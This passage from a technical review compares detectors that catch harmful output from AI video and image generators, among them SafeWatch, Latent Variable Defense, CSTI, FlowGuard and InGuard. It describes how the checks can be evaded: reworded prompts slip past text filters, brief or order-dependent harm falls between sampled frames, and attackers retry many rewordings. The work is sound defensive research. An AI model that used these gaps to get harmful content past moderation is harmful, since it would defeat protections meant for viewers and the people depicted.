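Here $Q_i$ represents policy $i$, $K_j$ represents patch $j$, and their product measures how well the two match. The sum runs over all the policies. If a patch's match with three policies is 6, 3 and 1, its relevance scores are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. SafeWatch keeps the highest-scoring patches for each policy and discards the rest. In tests, discarding up to 90 per cent of the patches lowered performance by less than 1 per cent.

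Finally, SafeWatch writes a description of the video, a yes-or-no verdict for each policy, and an explanation. This took 3.9 seconds per video on average, compared with 4.3 seconds for the unmodified InternVL2-8B and 23.9 seconds for LlavaGuard-34B, a larger guard model built for images.

Chen and colleagues report that SafeWatch averaged 72.0 per cent accuracy on AI-generated videos, compared with 44.8 per cent for GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI. Nahin, Askari and colleagues (2026), in *SafeLens*, later measured only 59.5 per cent for SafeWatch on generated videos from the same benchmark. The two results differed most for illegal activities, where SafeWatch's accuracy was 23.1 per cent in the later test and 76.2 per cent in the earlier one.

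Part of the difference comes from the scoring. In the original test, each harm category also contained harmless videos, and passing them counted toward SafeWatch's score. Nahin and colleagues put harmless videos in a separate category. Their method can understate how well a guard would work in practice, because it counts a violent video labeled as extremist as an error, even though a service would still block it.

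Wrong labels are another problem. Chen and colleagues collected 2 million videos and had several AI models discuss each label until they agreed, with people checking samples. Nahin and colleagues looked through some of the videos and found wrong labels. They then trained their own guard, SafeLens, on a filtered set of 48,000 videos.

SafeLens first runs a fast check that takes about 0.04 seconds, then a reasoning stage of about 5 seconds only if the first check is unsure. It takes 1.76 seconds on average, and its accuracy on the generated videos was 76.7 per cent. However, it recognized only 79.5 per cent of harmless videos as safe, compared with 90.8 per cent for SafeWatch. A service that blocked everything SafeLens flagged could lose about a fifth of its harmless videos, if they resembled those in the test. Average accuracy understates this problem because it gives harmless videos the same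 weight as each harm category, although they far outnumber harmful videos on most services.

### The operator pays for the video before blocking it

A guard takes four seconds to check a clip, which adds little to the 113 seconds that CogVideoX needs to generate it. If the guard blocks the clip, that generation time is wasted, and how much this matters depends on how many requests are harmful. If one in 100 is, the service spends about 1 per cent of its generation time on videos that it should block, which may be tolerable. But a person who makes 20 attempts at a harmful video uses nearly 38 minutes of processor time at CogVideoX's speed, even if the guard blocks every result.

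### Brief harm can fall between the sampled frames

A check that reads only some frames can miss a harmful image that appears briefly. Suppose it reads 8 evenly spaced frames from a 97-frame clip, and the image appears for six frames in a row at a random point. The chance that one of the sampled frames shows the image is about 8 × 6 / 97, or 49 per cent. If the image appears in only one frame, the chance is about 8 per cent.

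Longer videos make this worse if the number of sampled frames stays the same. Sixteen frames are about a third of a second apart in a five-second clip, but about 38 seconds apart in a ten-minute video. *Failures to Surface Harmful Contents in Video Large Language Models* (2025) shows that the longer a video is, the longer a harmful segment can last without appearing in any sampled frame. SafeWatch divides videos into events, which should help when harm fills a whole event, but a single frame from an event can still miss a brief act within it.

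An operator can avoid this problem by checking every frame, though this takes more computation. Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Temporal Moderation Gap* with harmful clips that had passed a check of 8 of their 97 frames. In about a third of the clips, the full check found an unsafe frame that the first had skipped, but the rest passed again.

### Some harm is not visible in any single frame

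A check that scores frames separately can't detect the sequential harms in T2VSafetyBench, however many frames it samples. One frame may show a person standing behind another at the top of a staircase, and a later one may show someone lying at the bottom, but only the order suggests a push. Such a check usually scores the video by its worst frame, which stays the same when the frames are shuffled. A harmful sequence and a meaningless jumble of the same frames therefore get the same result, whatever threshold the check uses.

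People often recognise harm that the frame check misses. Cao and colleagues showed 110 participants clips that had passed the check, and the participants chose to block 70.6 per cent of them, compared with 16.0 per cent of shuffled versions of those clips and 5.0 per cent of ordinary harmless clips. For harm built from a sequence of actions, plain benchmark prompts with no specially crafted wording produced such clips for about a third of the targets over four random starts.

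The researchers rebuilt a typical check from open-source tools, so their rates don't measure any company's service. The argument about shuffling doesn't apply to a guard model that reads several frames in order, as OpenAI's monitor may have done, but such a model can still handle order badly. Cao and colleagues found that shuffling real action clips barely changed the scores of X-CLIP, a model that matches videos to text. A detector they designed to use order did better. It ranked a harmful clip above a shuffled version of it about 74 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50 per cent. No category in OpenAI's Sora 2 table isolates harm that depends on the order of frames.

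### A live stream has no finished video to check

Output checks can keep viewers from seeing a harmful video only if the service withholds it until the check is done. On a live stream, the viewer may change the scene while watching, so the rest of the video may depend on choices the viewer hasn't made yet. If the service checks only at the end, it can still prevent someone from saving or sharing the video, but the viewer has already seen it.

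The service could hold back the whole video until the check is complete, but then the stream would no longer be live. The generator studied in *Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation* (Cao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) took 1.87 seconds to make one chunk and 13.1 seconds to make a whole seven-chunk clip. Viewers would therefore wait about seven times as long for the first picture, and they couldn't redirect the scene in the meantime.

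Checking frames during the stream helps, but the choice of frames still matters. Without any safeguard, the harmful requests in the test led to an average of 46.25 harmful frames out of 81. An image checker that checked one frame per second and stopped the stream when it detected harm reduced this average to 14.20. Checking all 16 frames in each second reduced it only to 9.36, because the checker missed some of the harm in the frames it checked.

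## Can a detector recognise a harmful video while it is being made?

Latent Variable Defense, which Pang and colleagues presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, can recognise harmful videos while three small, openly available generators are making them. On MagicTime, it caught 87 per cent of harmful videos after a tenth of the denoising steps and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of harmless ones. After two fifths of the steps, it caught 99 per cent and wrongly flagged 2 per cent. The method examines the generator's partial output without using the prompt or changing the generator. In the researchers' own tests, it also handled reworded requests and videos made from an uploaded picture.

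### The labelled videos

A detector has to learn from examples, and when Pang and colleagues started, nobody had published a labelled collection of harmful generated videos. They took prompts that other researchers had gathered from 4chan, an anonymous forum, and Lexica, a website where people share image prompts. They used MagicTime to generate 5,607 videos from these prompts, then removed duplicates and videos too poor to judge, which left 2,112 candidates.

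Pang and colleagues recruited 600 people online to label the candidate videos, and excluded 197 who failed an attention check. The remaining 403 watched 30 videos each, so each candidate received between five and six judgements on average, although some received only two. Participants who found a video unsafe assigned it to one or more of the five categories, which range from distorted or weird to political. A video stayed in a category only if more than half of the people who called it unsafe had put it there. The researchers combined these answers with their own assessments and kept 937 videos as harmful. All the participants lived in the United States, and the researchers acknowledge that people elsewhere might have different standards for what is unsafe.

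Pang and colleagues labelled the videos from the other two generators themselves, using the participants' answers as a guide, and counted 945 harmful videos from AnimateDiff and 931 from VideoCrafter.

The researchers say they set aside 20 per cent of the harmful videos for testing, which would be just under 190 per generator. But the test sets contain 203 harmful videos for MagicTime, 297 for AnimateDiff and 307 for VideoCrafter, and they don't explain the difference. They may have split each category separately. In that case, a video in two categories could be used for testing in one and training in the other, which would make the measured accuracy too high.

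### From unfinished video to verdict

During the first few of the generator's 50 denoising steps, Latent Variable Defense does the following:

1. It computes the estimated clean latent, the generator's current prediction of the final result.
2. The generator's decoder turns this estimate into frames, which form a blurry preview of the video.
3. A classifier trained for that particular step examines the preview and outputs 1 for harmful or 0 for harmless.
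4. After a fixed number of steps, the system counts the flags and stops the video if there are enough of them.

Written as a formula, the rule is to stop if

$$\sum_{i=1}^{\eta} s_i \;\ge\; \lambda\,\eta$$

Here $s_i$ is the output at step $i$, $\eta$ (eta) is the number of steps checked, and $\lambda$ (lambda) is the share of those steps that must raise a flag for the system to stop the video. Suppose the system checks five steps and the outputs are 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, which makes three flags. With $\lambda = 0.6$ the threshold is 0.6 × 5 = 3, so the system stops the video. With $\lambda = 1$ all five steps would have to raise a flag, so the video continues.

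Each step has its own classifier because a preview from step 2 looks very different from one from step 20. Pang and colleagues built the classifiers on VideoMAE, a network that had already learned general features of video by filling in hidden parts of clips. They added a few layers on top and trained each classifier for less than ten minutes. The approach assumes that harmful videos of the same type come from similar latents, so that a classifier can learn what they have in common. It also depends on the sampler adding no fresh randomness during generation.

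The system can sometimes stop before the last of the $\eta$ steps. In the example, the third flag comes at step 4 and settles the verdict, so the system could stop there. Pang and colleagues suggest a faster shortcut, which compares the number of flags so far with $\lambda$ times the number of steps so far. Taken literally, this would stop any video flagged at step 1, because one flag out of one is always enough. The step-1 classifiers wrongly flagged 32 per cent of harmless MagicTime videos, so the shortcut would cause many more false alarms than the main results show. Those results must have come from counting flags over all $\eta$ steps.

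### Accuracy on three generators

Pang and colleagues tried three values of $\lambda$ (0.3, 0.6 and 1) for each number of steps, on equal numbers of harmful and harmless videos. The table shows the value that gave the highest accuracy.

| Generator | Steps checked (η) | Best λ | True positive rate | True negative rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MagicTime | 3 | 1 | 91% | 90% | 90% |
| MagicTime | 5 | 1 | 87% | 95% | 91% |
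| MagicTime | 10 | 1 | 84% | 99% | 92% |
| MagicTime | 20 | 0.6 | 99% | 98% | 99% |
| AnimateDiff | 3 | 1 | 89% | 93% | 91% |
| AnimateDiff | 5 | 1 | 85% | 97% | 91% |
| AnimateDiff | 10 | 1 | 81% | 99% | 90% |
| AnimateDiff | 20 | 0.6 | 95% | 88% | 92% |
| VideoCrafter | 3 | 1 | 80% | 87% | 84% |
| VideoCrafter | 5 | 1 | 75% | 93% | 84% |
| VideoCrafter | 10 | 0.6 | 94% | 71% | 83% |
| VideoCrafter | 20 | 0.6 | 94% | 87% | 91% |

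Detection was worst on VideoCrafter at the early steps because its first previews show so little. Pang and colleagues found only disorder in its preview from step 1, whereas those from the other two generators, MagicTime and AnimateDiff, already showed a rough outline. In an earlier version of the paper, from July 2024, they report that classifiers for a single category were right about 80 per cent of the time at VideoCrafter's first step and about 95 per cent from the second. For MagicTime and AnimateDiff, these classifiers were nearly perfect from the first step in most categories.

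That is hard to reconcile with the results for the complete system, which was right only 81 per cent of the time on MagicTime when it used the first step alone. One reason may be that the single-category classifiers were scored on videos used for evaluation during training, while the complete system was scored on a separate test set. The way the system combines categories may also matter. Each step has five classifiers, one per category, and the paper doesn't say how their outputs become a single flag. If any one classifier can raise the flag, their false alarms add up. Five classifiers that each wrongly flag 7 per cent of harmless videos would together flag about 30 per cent, assuming independent errors, which is close to the 32 per cent measured at MagicTime's first step.

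### Why the best threshold changes with the number of steps

The table shows how the threshold affects detection on MagicTime for all three values of $\lambda$. Each cell gives the true positive rate, then the true negative rate.

| Steps checked (η) | λ = 0.3 | λ = 0.6 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 98% / 34% | 95% / 67% | 91% / 90% |
| 5 | 99% / 40% | 97% / 64% | 87% / 95% |
| 10 | 99% / 40% | 99% / 77% | 84% / 99% |
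| 20 | 99% / 74% | 99% / 98% | 81% / 100% |

The early classifiers flag too many harmless videos. With three steps and $\lambda = 0.3$, a single flag is enough to stop a video, and the system stops two thirds of the harmless ones. Requiring all three flags reduces this to 10 per cent. If each classifier wrongly flagged 32 per cent of harmless videos and their mistakes were independent, all three would flag only about 3 per cent (0.32³), so they probably tend to flag the same harmless videos.

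When the system checks 20 steps and requires a flag at every one, a harmful video gets through if even one classifier misses it, and 19 per cent of harmful videos did. At $\lambda = 0.6$ the system needs only 12 of the 20 flags, so it can still catch a video that a few classifiers miss. Pang and colleagues note in their conference slides that the best $\lambda$ falls as the system checks more steps.

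A lower threshold would normally cause more false alarms, but at 20 steps it caused very few, apparently because the later previews corrected the earlier ones. After 10 steps, 23 per cent of harmless MagicTime videos had at least six flags, but after 20 steps only 2 per cent had at least 12. Nearly all the harmless videos that looked harmful in the first 10 steps must therefore have received fewer than six flags in the next 10. This fits how videos form, with broad shapes appearing before details.

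The area under the ROC curve, or AUC, doesn't depend on the choice of $\lambda$. Here it is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful video gets more flags than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing would give 0.5. For MagicTime, the AUC rose from 0.80 with one step to 0.91 with three, 0.94 with five, 0.95 with 10 and 1.00, after rounding, with 20. For VideoCrafter, it rose from 0.72 with one step to 0.97 with 20. So checking more steps helps separate harmful from harmless videos, even where the accuracy in the first table barely changes.

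The most accurate setting in a balanced test isn't necessarily the best one for a service. Suppose MagicTime makes 10,000 videos, of which 100 are harmful. At the rates in the table, the three main settings would have these results:

| Setting | Harmful videos stopped | Harmless videos stopped |
|---|---|---|
| η = 5, λ = 1 | 87 | 495 |
| η = 10, λ = 1 | 84 | 99 |
| η = 20, λ = 0.6 | 99 | 198 |

The setting with 99 per cent accuracy stops twice as many harmless videos as the setting with 92 per cent. An operator who worries most about annoying customers might prefer the less accurate setting, even though it lets through 16 harmful videos instead of one.

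However, the test was too small to settle such a choice. With 203 harmless videos, the difference between true negative rates of 99 and 98 per cent is about two videos. Even if the strictest setting made no mistakes on these videos, its real false positive rate could still be about 1.5 per cent, which would mean losing around 150 of every 10,000 harmless videos.

### The tenfold saving and the 99 per cent accuracy

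In their abstract, Pang and colleagues report that the method cuts time and computing resources tenfold and reaches accuracies of 99, 92 and 91 per cent on the three generators, but these figures come from different settings. The tenfold saving comes from stopping after five of the 50 steps, where accuracy was 91 per cent on MagicTime and AnimateDiff and 84 per cent on VideoCrafter. The higher accuracies come from checking 20 steps, which cuts generation time by a factor of 2.5.

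The July 2024 version of the paper gives the times in seconds:

| Denoising steps run | MagicTime | AnimateDiff | VideoCrafter | Accuracy on MagicTime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 90% |
| 5 | 8 | 3 | 5 | 91% |
| 10 | 17 | 5 | 11 | 92% |
| 20 | 34 | 11 | 23 | 99% |
| 50 (full video) | 85.4 | 27 | 56.9 | |

On MagicTime, going from 3 to 10 steps adds 12 seconds and two percentage points of accuracy, and going from 10 to 20 adds another 17 seconds and seven points. An operator could save some of that time by stopping as soon as the verdict is certain. A harmful video flagged at every step reaches the required 12 flags at step 12, after about 20 seconds, a saving of about four times.

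The times are almost exactly proportional to the number of steps, so they apparently exclude the time spent decoding each preview and running the classifiers on it. Checking 20 steps means decoding 20 previews, whereas ordinary generation decodes only once. The true saving is therefore smaller than tenfold or 2.5-fold, but these figures don't show by how much.

The system also saves time only on videos that it stops. A harmless video still takes all 50 steps, plus the time for the checks. If one video in 100 is harmful, stopping 87 per cent of the harmful ones a tenth of the way through saves less than 1 per cent of the service's total generation time. Wrongly stopping harmless videos would save nearly six times as much, but customers would lose videos they wanted. Pang and colleagues give the tenfold figure for a service that receives many harmful requests, which could happen if someone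 sends hundreds of reworded requests to find one that works. The system would then spend about 8 seconds on each harmful MagicTime video that it stops, instead of 85.

### Comparison with a check on the finished video

No earlier defence had been built for harmful video generation, so Pang and colleagues adapted two image defences. Safe Latent Diffusion steers the generator away from harmful content instead of stopping it. Unsafe Diffusion (Qu and colleagues, 2023) is an output detector with a separate classifier for each type of harm. To make the comparison fair, they replaced Unsafe Diffusion's image classifier with VideoMAE and trained it on the same number of examples.

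On MagicTime, this output detector caught 98 per cent of the harmful videos but let through only 56 per cent of the harmless ones, for an accuracy of 77 per cent. It let through 68 per cent of the harmless videos on AnimateDiff and 65 per cent on VideoCrafter. Latent Variable Defense was more accurate on all three generators at every number of steps from 3 to 20.

Latent Variable Defense did better with blurry previews than the output detector did with finished videos, mostly because it required several classifiers to agree, whereas the output detector gave one verdict per video. When Latent Variable Defense used only the verdict from the first step, its accuracy was 81 per cent on MagicTime and 85 per cent on AnimateDiff, compared with the output detector's 77 and 82. On VideoCrafter it was 72 per cent, compared with 80. An output check might also improve with several classifiers, or with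 a higher threshold, since the detector flagged 44 per cent of harmless videos. Pang and colleagues didn't test either option.

Later work suggests that these videos are difficult to judge even when complete. In *VSG-Safe* (2026), Zhang, Jiang and colleagues tested eight output detectors on UGVD, which appears to be the collection that Pang and colleagues published. The Unsafe Diffusion image classifier got 51.9 per cent right. Their own detector, which tracks people and objects across frames and works out how they relate, did best, at 77.2 per cent. The labels may be part of the difficulty. More than half of the harmful MagicTime videos are labelled distorted or terrifying, and a detector designed to find nudity or weapons is not built to flag a twisted face. Latent Variable Defense had the advantage of being trained on these labels.

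Pang and colleagues also combined the two methods, giving each equal weight in the final score. The table below shows the accuracy of Latent Variable Defense alone and combined with the output detector.

| Generator | Output detector alone | 3 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MagicTime | 77% | 90% → 92% | 91% → 92% | 92% → 94% | 99% → 98% |
| AnimateDiff | 82% | 91% → 91% | 91% → 91% | 90% → 90% | 92% → 92% |
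| VideoCrafter | 80% | 84% → 84% | 84% → 83% | 83% → 89% | 91% → 91% |

Adding Latent Variable Defense to an existing output detector brings a large improvement. On MagicTime, three early checks raised the true negative rate from 56 to 95 per cent. Adding the output detector to Latent Variable Defense brings little or no gain, except on VideoCrafter with 10 steps. Combining them also loses the computation saved by stopping early, because the output detector needs the finished video to provide its half of the score. An operator could instead stop the clearest cases early and send only the rest to the output detector, but the experiment didn't test this.

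### Pornographic deepfakes of famous people

A deepfake is a fabricated image or video of a real person. Pang and colleagues tested whether their method would stop pornographic deepfakes, using 50 prompts for each of five famous people: two politicians, a businessman, an actress and a singer. They used the existing classifiers, which had learned to recognise pornography but not particular faces.

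On AnimateDiff and VideoCrafter, the system caught between 92 and 98 per cent of the videos for every person. On MagicTime, its rates were in the same range for the businessman, the actress and the singer, but only 80 and 78 per cent for the two politicians. If each prompt produced one video, a rate of 78 per cent let 11 out of 50 through. Pang and colleagues don't explain the lower rates.

These are only true positive rates. The experiment included no harmless videos of the same people, so it doesn't show whether the system would wrongly stop a clip of one of the politicians giving a speech. It also doesn't show that the system can recognise deepfakes, because the system stops these videos for being pornographic. That works for a service that bans all pornography. A service that allows adult content but forbids sexual videos of real people would need to identify the person, and a face may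 not be recognisable until much later in the process. The pornography classifiers are also unlikely to flag a fabricated video of a politician taking a bribe, because it contains no nudity.

### What the method needs, and where the evidence is thin

Pang and colleagues trained 250 classifiers for each generator, one for each of five categories at each of 50 steps. An operator needs classifiers only for the steps the system checks, so 25 for five steps or 100 for 20. Each takes less than ten minutes to train, so 100 take under 17 hours, although Pang and colleagues call the training burden a major issue. Collecting the examples is more work. At 85 seconds each, the 5,607 MagicTime videos took about 133 hours to generate, and then hundreds of people had to watch them. Because each generator had its own classifiers, an operator who switches to a new model would probably have to repeat much of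 this work. A new type of harm would also need its own examples and its own classifier at every step.

The results for political videos are weak evidence because there were so few of them. MagicTime's collection has only 39. A fifth of these, about eight, were used for testing, so a single mistake changes the measured accuracy by more than 12 percentage points. AnimateDiff and VideoCrafter produced 75 and 79, which is still few. Pang and colleagues report that accuracy was lower for political videos than for other categories when the system checked only a few steps, but reached nearly 95 per cent with 20 steps. They attribute the lower accuracy to a lack of training examples. Another possible reason is that political harm often lies in details that form late, such as faces and symbols. The experiment had too few political videos to distinguish between these explanations.

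The choice of generators is a bigger limitation. AnimateDiff dates from 2023, and MagicTime and the tested version of VideoCrafter date from 2024. All three extend Stable Diffusion, an image generator, and make short clips in which the harmful content is often visible throughout. Zhang and colleagues say the collection has a limited variety of shots and types of content, and that harmful generated videos have since shifted from brief clips of a single object to longer ones that tell a story. An outline at step 5 may be enough to recognise a naked body, but a threat that develops over several shots could be much harder to see in a blurry preview. Pang and colleagues expect that more complex generators may require checks at more steps, which would mean training more classifiers and stopping later.

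## Which signals inside the generator reveal harm early?

Since 2025, researchers have tested several new signals for detecting harm early, almost all on image generators. The main exceptions, Latent Variable Defense and Khatri and Prabhu's probe of CogVideoX, work on video. Image and video generators remove noise in the same way, so the same signals exist in both, but a still image has no sequence of events to judge.

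Four methods show the range of signals available. In-Generation Detection reads the noise the network predicts. Conditional Semantic Trajectory Interception (CSTI) measures how the prompt changes the network's internal activity. FlowGuard and InGuard read the latent, where the picture is forming.

### Why a reworded request shows up in the predicted noise

A detector that uses the generator's internal calculations doesn't depend on the prompt filter's decision. However the prompt is worded, the network can only produce a harmful video by predicting noise whose removal yields one.

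Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Seeing It Before It Happens* on Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open image generator from 2022. They used an automated method to reword sexual prompts from I2P, a collection of harmful prompts for image generators. The plain and reworded prompts formed separate groups in a plot of the text embeddings (the vectors from the text encoder), so a filter trained on plain prompts could easily miss the reworded ones. The two groups overlapped in a plot of the predicted noise. Such plots reduce thousands of numbers to two dimensions and can mislead, so a detector's accuracy is better evidence.

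In-Generation Detection detects harm by feeding the predicted noise from step 5 of 50 into a small neural network. The network's training set contained 1,400 harmful prompts, 200 from each of I2P's seven categories, and 1,400 captions of ordinary photographs, but no reworded requests.

The detector was right 91.0 per cent of the time on 647 new plain prompts and 647 captions. It was right 93.9 per cent of the time on a separate set of sexual prompts, most of them reworded using five published methods. Rewording made almost no difference within that second set. Accuracy was 94.3 per cent on the 200 prompts left in their original wording and 93.0 to 94.8 per cent on the five kinds of rewording.

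The false positive rate varied more between tests. With the threshold set to catch 95 per cent of harmful requests, the detector wrongly flagged 26 per cent of the captions in the first test and 7 per cent in the second. Even for plain sexual prompts alone, the rate was 26 per cent in one sample and 6 per cent in the other.

Yang, Huang and colleagues also report that prompt filters did far worse, with OpenAI's moderation service right 58 per cent of the time on plain prompts and 66 per cent on reworded ones. But a filter that ranks requests well can still have low accuracy if its threshold is badly placed. The gap is smaller when measured by AUC, which does not depend on the threshold. GuardT2I, a filter that translates the text embedding back into ordinary language and checks the result, scored 0.97 on reworded requests, compared with 0.98 for In-Generation Detection. On plain prompts the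 scores were 0.87 and 0.95.

### The difference that the prompt makes

Classifier-free guidance already runs the network twice at each step, once with the prompt and once without it. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Guidance Becomes a Guard*, use these two runs for detection. Their method, CSTI, takes the activations (the numbers that a layer of the network outputs) from a layer near the middle and subtracts one run from the other:

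$$D_t = H_t^{p} - H_t^{\varnothing}$$

Here $H_t^{p}$ denotes the activations at step $t$ with the prompt, and $H_t^{\varnothing}$ those without it. The layer outputs many numbers, called channels, at each position in the picture. For each channel, CSTI keeps only the mean and the root mean square of the differences across all positions. The root mean square measures the size of the differences regardless of sign. If the differences at four positions are 0.3, −0.3, 0.5 and −0.5, their mean is 0, as if the prompt had no effect, but their root mean square is 0.41. With both statistics, CSTI caught 94.5 per cent of harmful requests at a 5 per cent false positive rate, compared with 85.9 per cent with the mean alone and 82.6 per cent with the root mean square alone.

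CSTI records these statistics at steps 5, 10 and 15 of 50 and compresses them into 128 numbers, whose weighted sum is the risk score. It makes one decision, after step 15. The statistics from step 5 alone were enough to catch 88 per cent of requests for nudity and 85 per cent of those for violence at the same false positive rate.

Each detector needs only 144 examples of a concept, such as nudity, and 256 harmless examples, none of them reworded to evade a filter. To set the threshold, Li and colleagues score another 200 harmless prompts. CSTI stops generating a picture if at most 14 of those 200 prompts score at least as high. In theory, this keeps the average false positive rate at or below 7.5 per cent if the harmless requests in use resemble those 200 prompts.

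The measured rate averaged 4.2 per cent. But when Li and colleagues built detectors on a single step and set their thresholds in the same way, the rates averaged between 10.4 and 15.9 per cent, well above the limit. The harmless test prompts therefore probably differed from the 200 in some way that affected the rates. An operator would face the same problem if its sample of harmless prompts didn't represent what customers ask for.

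Long videos could also be a problem for CSTI. If it averaged over every position in every frame, a harmful moment might barely change the statistics.

### Results on the same requests

Li and colleagues ran several other methods on the same requests, so theirs is the only like-for-like comparison of these signals. One of these methods is Wukong, described in *Wukong Framework for Not Safe For Work Detection in Text-to-Image systems* (Liu, Zhang and Long, 2025). It reads the network's features at an early step and reuses some of the weights that the generator uses to relate parts of the picture to words in the prompt. Another is the detection part of Detect-and-Guide, a steering method that uses the same relation to locate harmful concepts. The others are In-Generation Detection and three prompt filters, including GuardT2I and Latent Guard, which both read the text embedding.

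The table shows the share of harmful requests each method catches when it wrongly flags 5 per cent of harmless ones. The requests include plain and reworded prompts, and nudity and violence count equally.

| Method | Signal | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Z-Image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW Text Classifier | prompt | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
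| GuardT2I | text embedding | 40.0% | 39.9% | 40.7% | 41.8% | 40.3% |
| Latent Guard | text embedding | 40.3% | 40.3% | 42.0% | 42.8% | 41.2% |
| Detect-and-Guide | word–picture relation | 49.3% | 54.0% | 42.7% | 60.0% | 55.4% |
| Wukong | early features | 84.2% | 86.9% | 80.0% | 77.6% | 76.2% |
| In-Generation Detection | predicted noise | 90.8% | 87.1% | 83.8% | 75.9% | 79.8% |
| CSTI | effect of the prompt on activations | 94.9% | 94.8% | 94.8% | 92.4% | 95.8% |

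CSTI, In-Generation Detection and Wukong all caught far more than the prompt filters did. In-Generation Detection did worse on the two newest generators, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Z-Image, which, like CogVideoX, are built on transformers. CSTI still performed well on both, although it caught only 78 per cent of one collection of reworded requests on Stable Diffusion 3.5.

The gap between CSTI and the other two may be smaller than it looks. Li and colleagues had to adapt some rival methods to generators they weren't designed for, and researchers usually tune their own method best. FlowGuard and InGuard weren't part of the comparison, and each used its own test set, so their figures can't be ranked against those in the table.

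### Turning the latent into a rough picture

FlowGuard makes a preview of the unfinished picture and classifies it, much as Latent Variable Defense does with video. But Latent Variable Defense uses the generator's own decoder, which is slow, and a separate set of classifiers for each step. Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *FLOWGUARD*, replace the decoder with a linear one:

$$\hat x = Wz + b$$

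Each colour value in the preview $\hat x$ is a weighted sum of numbers from the latent $z$, plus a constant. The weights $W$ and constants $b$ are fitted to match the full decoder's output, and as few as 100 examples are enough. The preview is 128 by 128 pixels, blurred and slightly off in colour, but the scene is still recognizable.

FlowGuard decodes the noisy latent rather than the estimated clean latent, so its previews are full of speckle. A low-pass filter removes some of the speckle by keeping only the broad patterns in the preview. This also discards fine detail, but the generator has formed hardly any at an early step.

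A single classifier then checks the previews from every step and every generator. Yang, Fan and colleagues trained it on about 23,000 pictures from five generators, using labels that a vision-language model had assigned based on the finished images. They started with nearly clean previews from steps 30 to 49, then moved back to noisier ones from step 20.

The published algorithm has 16 lines:

- **Lines 1 and 2** fill the latent with random noise and set the label to 0, for harmless.
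- **Lines 3 and 4** start a loop that counts $t$ down from the total number of steps to 1, running one denoising step each time.
- **Line 5** checks whether $t$ is on the operator's list of steps to inspect. If it isn't, the loop moves on to the next step.
- **Line 6** turns the new latent into a preview with the linear decoder.
- **Line 7** applies the low-pass filter.
- **Line 8** runs the classifier, which outputs a probability $p_t$ that the picture is harmful.
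- **Lines 9 to 11** compare $p_t$ with a threshold, normally 0.5. If $p_t$ reaches it, the program changes the label to 1 and returns it without a picture, which ends the run.
- **Lines 12 to 14** close the two conditions and the loop.
- **Lines 15 and 16** apply only if no check has ended the run. The full decoder makes the final picture, and the program returns it with the label 0.

Latent Variable Defense requires flags at a set share of steps, but here a single score above the threshold stops the picture, so each added check is another chance of a false alarm. Yang, Fan and colleagues report accuracy for one step at a time, so the false positive rate of the full algorithm is unknown.

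At step 20 of 50, FlowGuard caught 88 to 94 per cent of harmful pictures from the five generators in its training set. For four generators outside that set, it caught 87 per cent (Qwen-Image), 85 per cent (Z-Image), 66 per cent (SDXL) and 65 per cent (Stable Diffusion 3.5). The published precision and recall imply that it wrongly flagged about 8 per cent of harmless pictures from Stable Diffusion 3 and more than a quarter from Qwen-Image.

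Yang, Fan and colleagues compared FlowGuard only with detectors built for finished pictures, which they didn't retrain on noisy previews. One of these detectors flagged every preview as harmful. That is good evidence that an ordinary output check won't work if it is simply run earlier, but the comparison doesn't show how FlowGuard performs against other detectors that work during generation. They also didn't test reworded requests separately.

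### Reading the estimated clean latent directly

*InGuard* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese company Alibaba, works on both the text embedding and the latent. It first uses a small classifier to grade the text embedding, then blocks the worst requests, passes the harmless ones unchanged, and sends the rest to a component called SAGE. SAGE estimates which words push the embedding towards 34 forbidden concepts, then removes the part of those words' vectors that points in the forbidden directions. This made 30 to 68 per cent of the harmful pictures from requests sent to SAGE safe, depending on the generator.

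A detector then examines every picture that the generator starts, to catch what the earlier stages missed. The five generators in the study use flow matching, in which the network predicts a velocity $v$, the direction from noise to clean latent. The estimated clean latent is

$$\hat x_1 = x_t + (1-t)\,v$$

Here $x_t$ is the current latent, and $t$ runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for a clean latent. If one number in the latent is 0.4 at $t = 0.5$ and its predicted velocity is 1.2, the estimate is 0.4 + 0.5 × 1.2 = 1.0.

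InGuard reads this estimate directly, without decoding it into a picture. Wang and colleagues adapted an image-recognition network to read latents. They encoded ordinary photographs as latents and trained the network to produce the same features from each latent as an unmodified copy produced from the photograph. Then they trained it on pictures from the target generator, which a vision-language model had labelled for pornography, gore and five cartoon characters. With the photograph training, 5,000 labelled pictures from Z-Image-Turbo, a fast version of Z-Image, worked about as well as 20,000 without it.

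The generators in this study need only 9 to 20 steps, and the detector checks once, about halfway through (after step 4 of 9, 5 of 10 or 9 of 20). For these kinds of harm, it did almost as well as checking the finished picture. On Z-Image-Turbo it caught 95.6 per cent of harmful pictures and interfered with 9.4 per cent of harmless ones, while the same kind of network caught 95.5 per cent and interfered with 8.8 per cent when run on finished pictures. On all five generators, the detector's average F1 score, which combines the share of harmful pictures caught with the share of flags that are correct, was within 1.7 percentage points of the score on finished pictures.

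With all three parts in place, between 97.9 and 98.8 per cent of requests ended in a safe picture or a refusal. Without safeguards, between 44 and 57 per cent of the pictures were safe. InGuard refused or noticeably altered 2.6 to 4.5 per cent of harmless requests, compared with 9.3 to 10.6 per cent for a conventional prompt filter and output check.

These last figures count only requests where both the prompt and the original picture were harmless. They exclude risky-sounding prompts that lead to harmless pictures, which are the most likely to cause false alarms. This may be why the whole system appears to interfere less often than its latent detector alone. The conventional system also blocked prompts at a lower level of sexual content, so part of the difference comes from its stricter threshold.

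### Do these signals inherit the prompt filter's weakness?

At the first denoising step, the latent is pure noise for every request, so any systematic difference in the predicted noise between harmful and harmless requests can come only from the text embedding. At later steps, the latent also contains the partly formed video, and the prediction depends on both the video and the text. A detector that uses the predicted noise at step 5 may therefore be measuring mostly the network's response to the prompt. If a reworded prompt produced a harmless-looking early response and the harm formed later, the detector could miss it, much as a prompt filter would.

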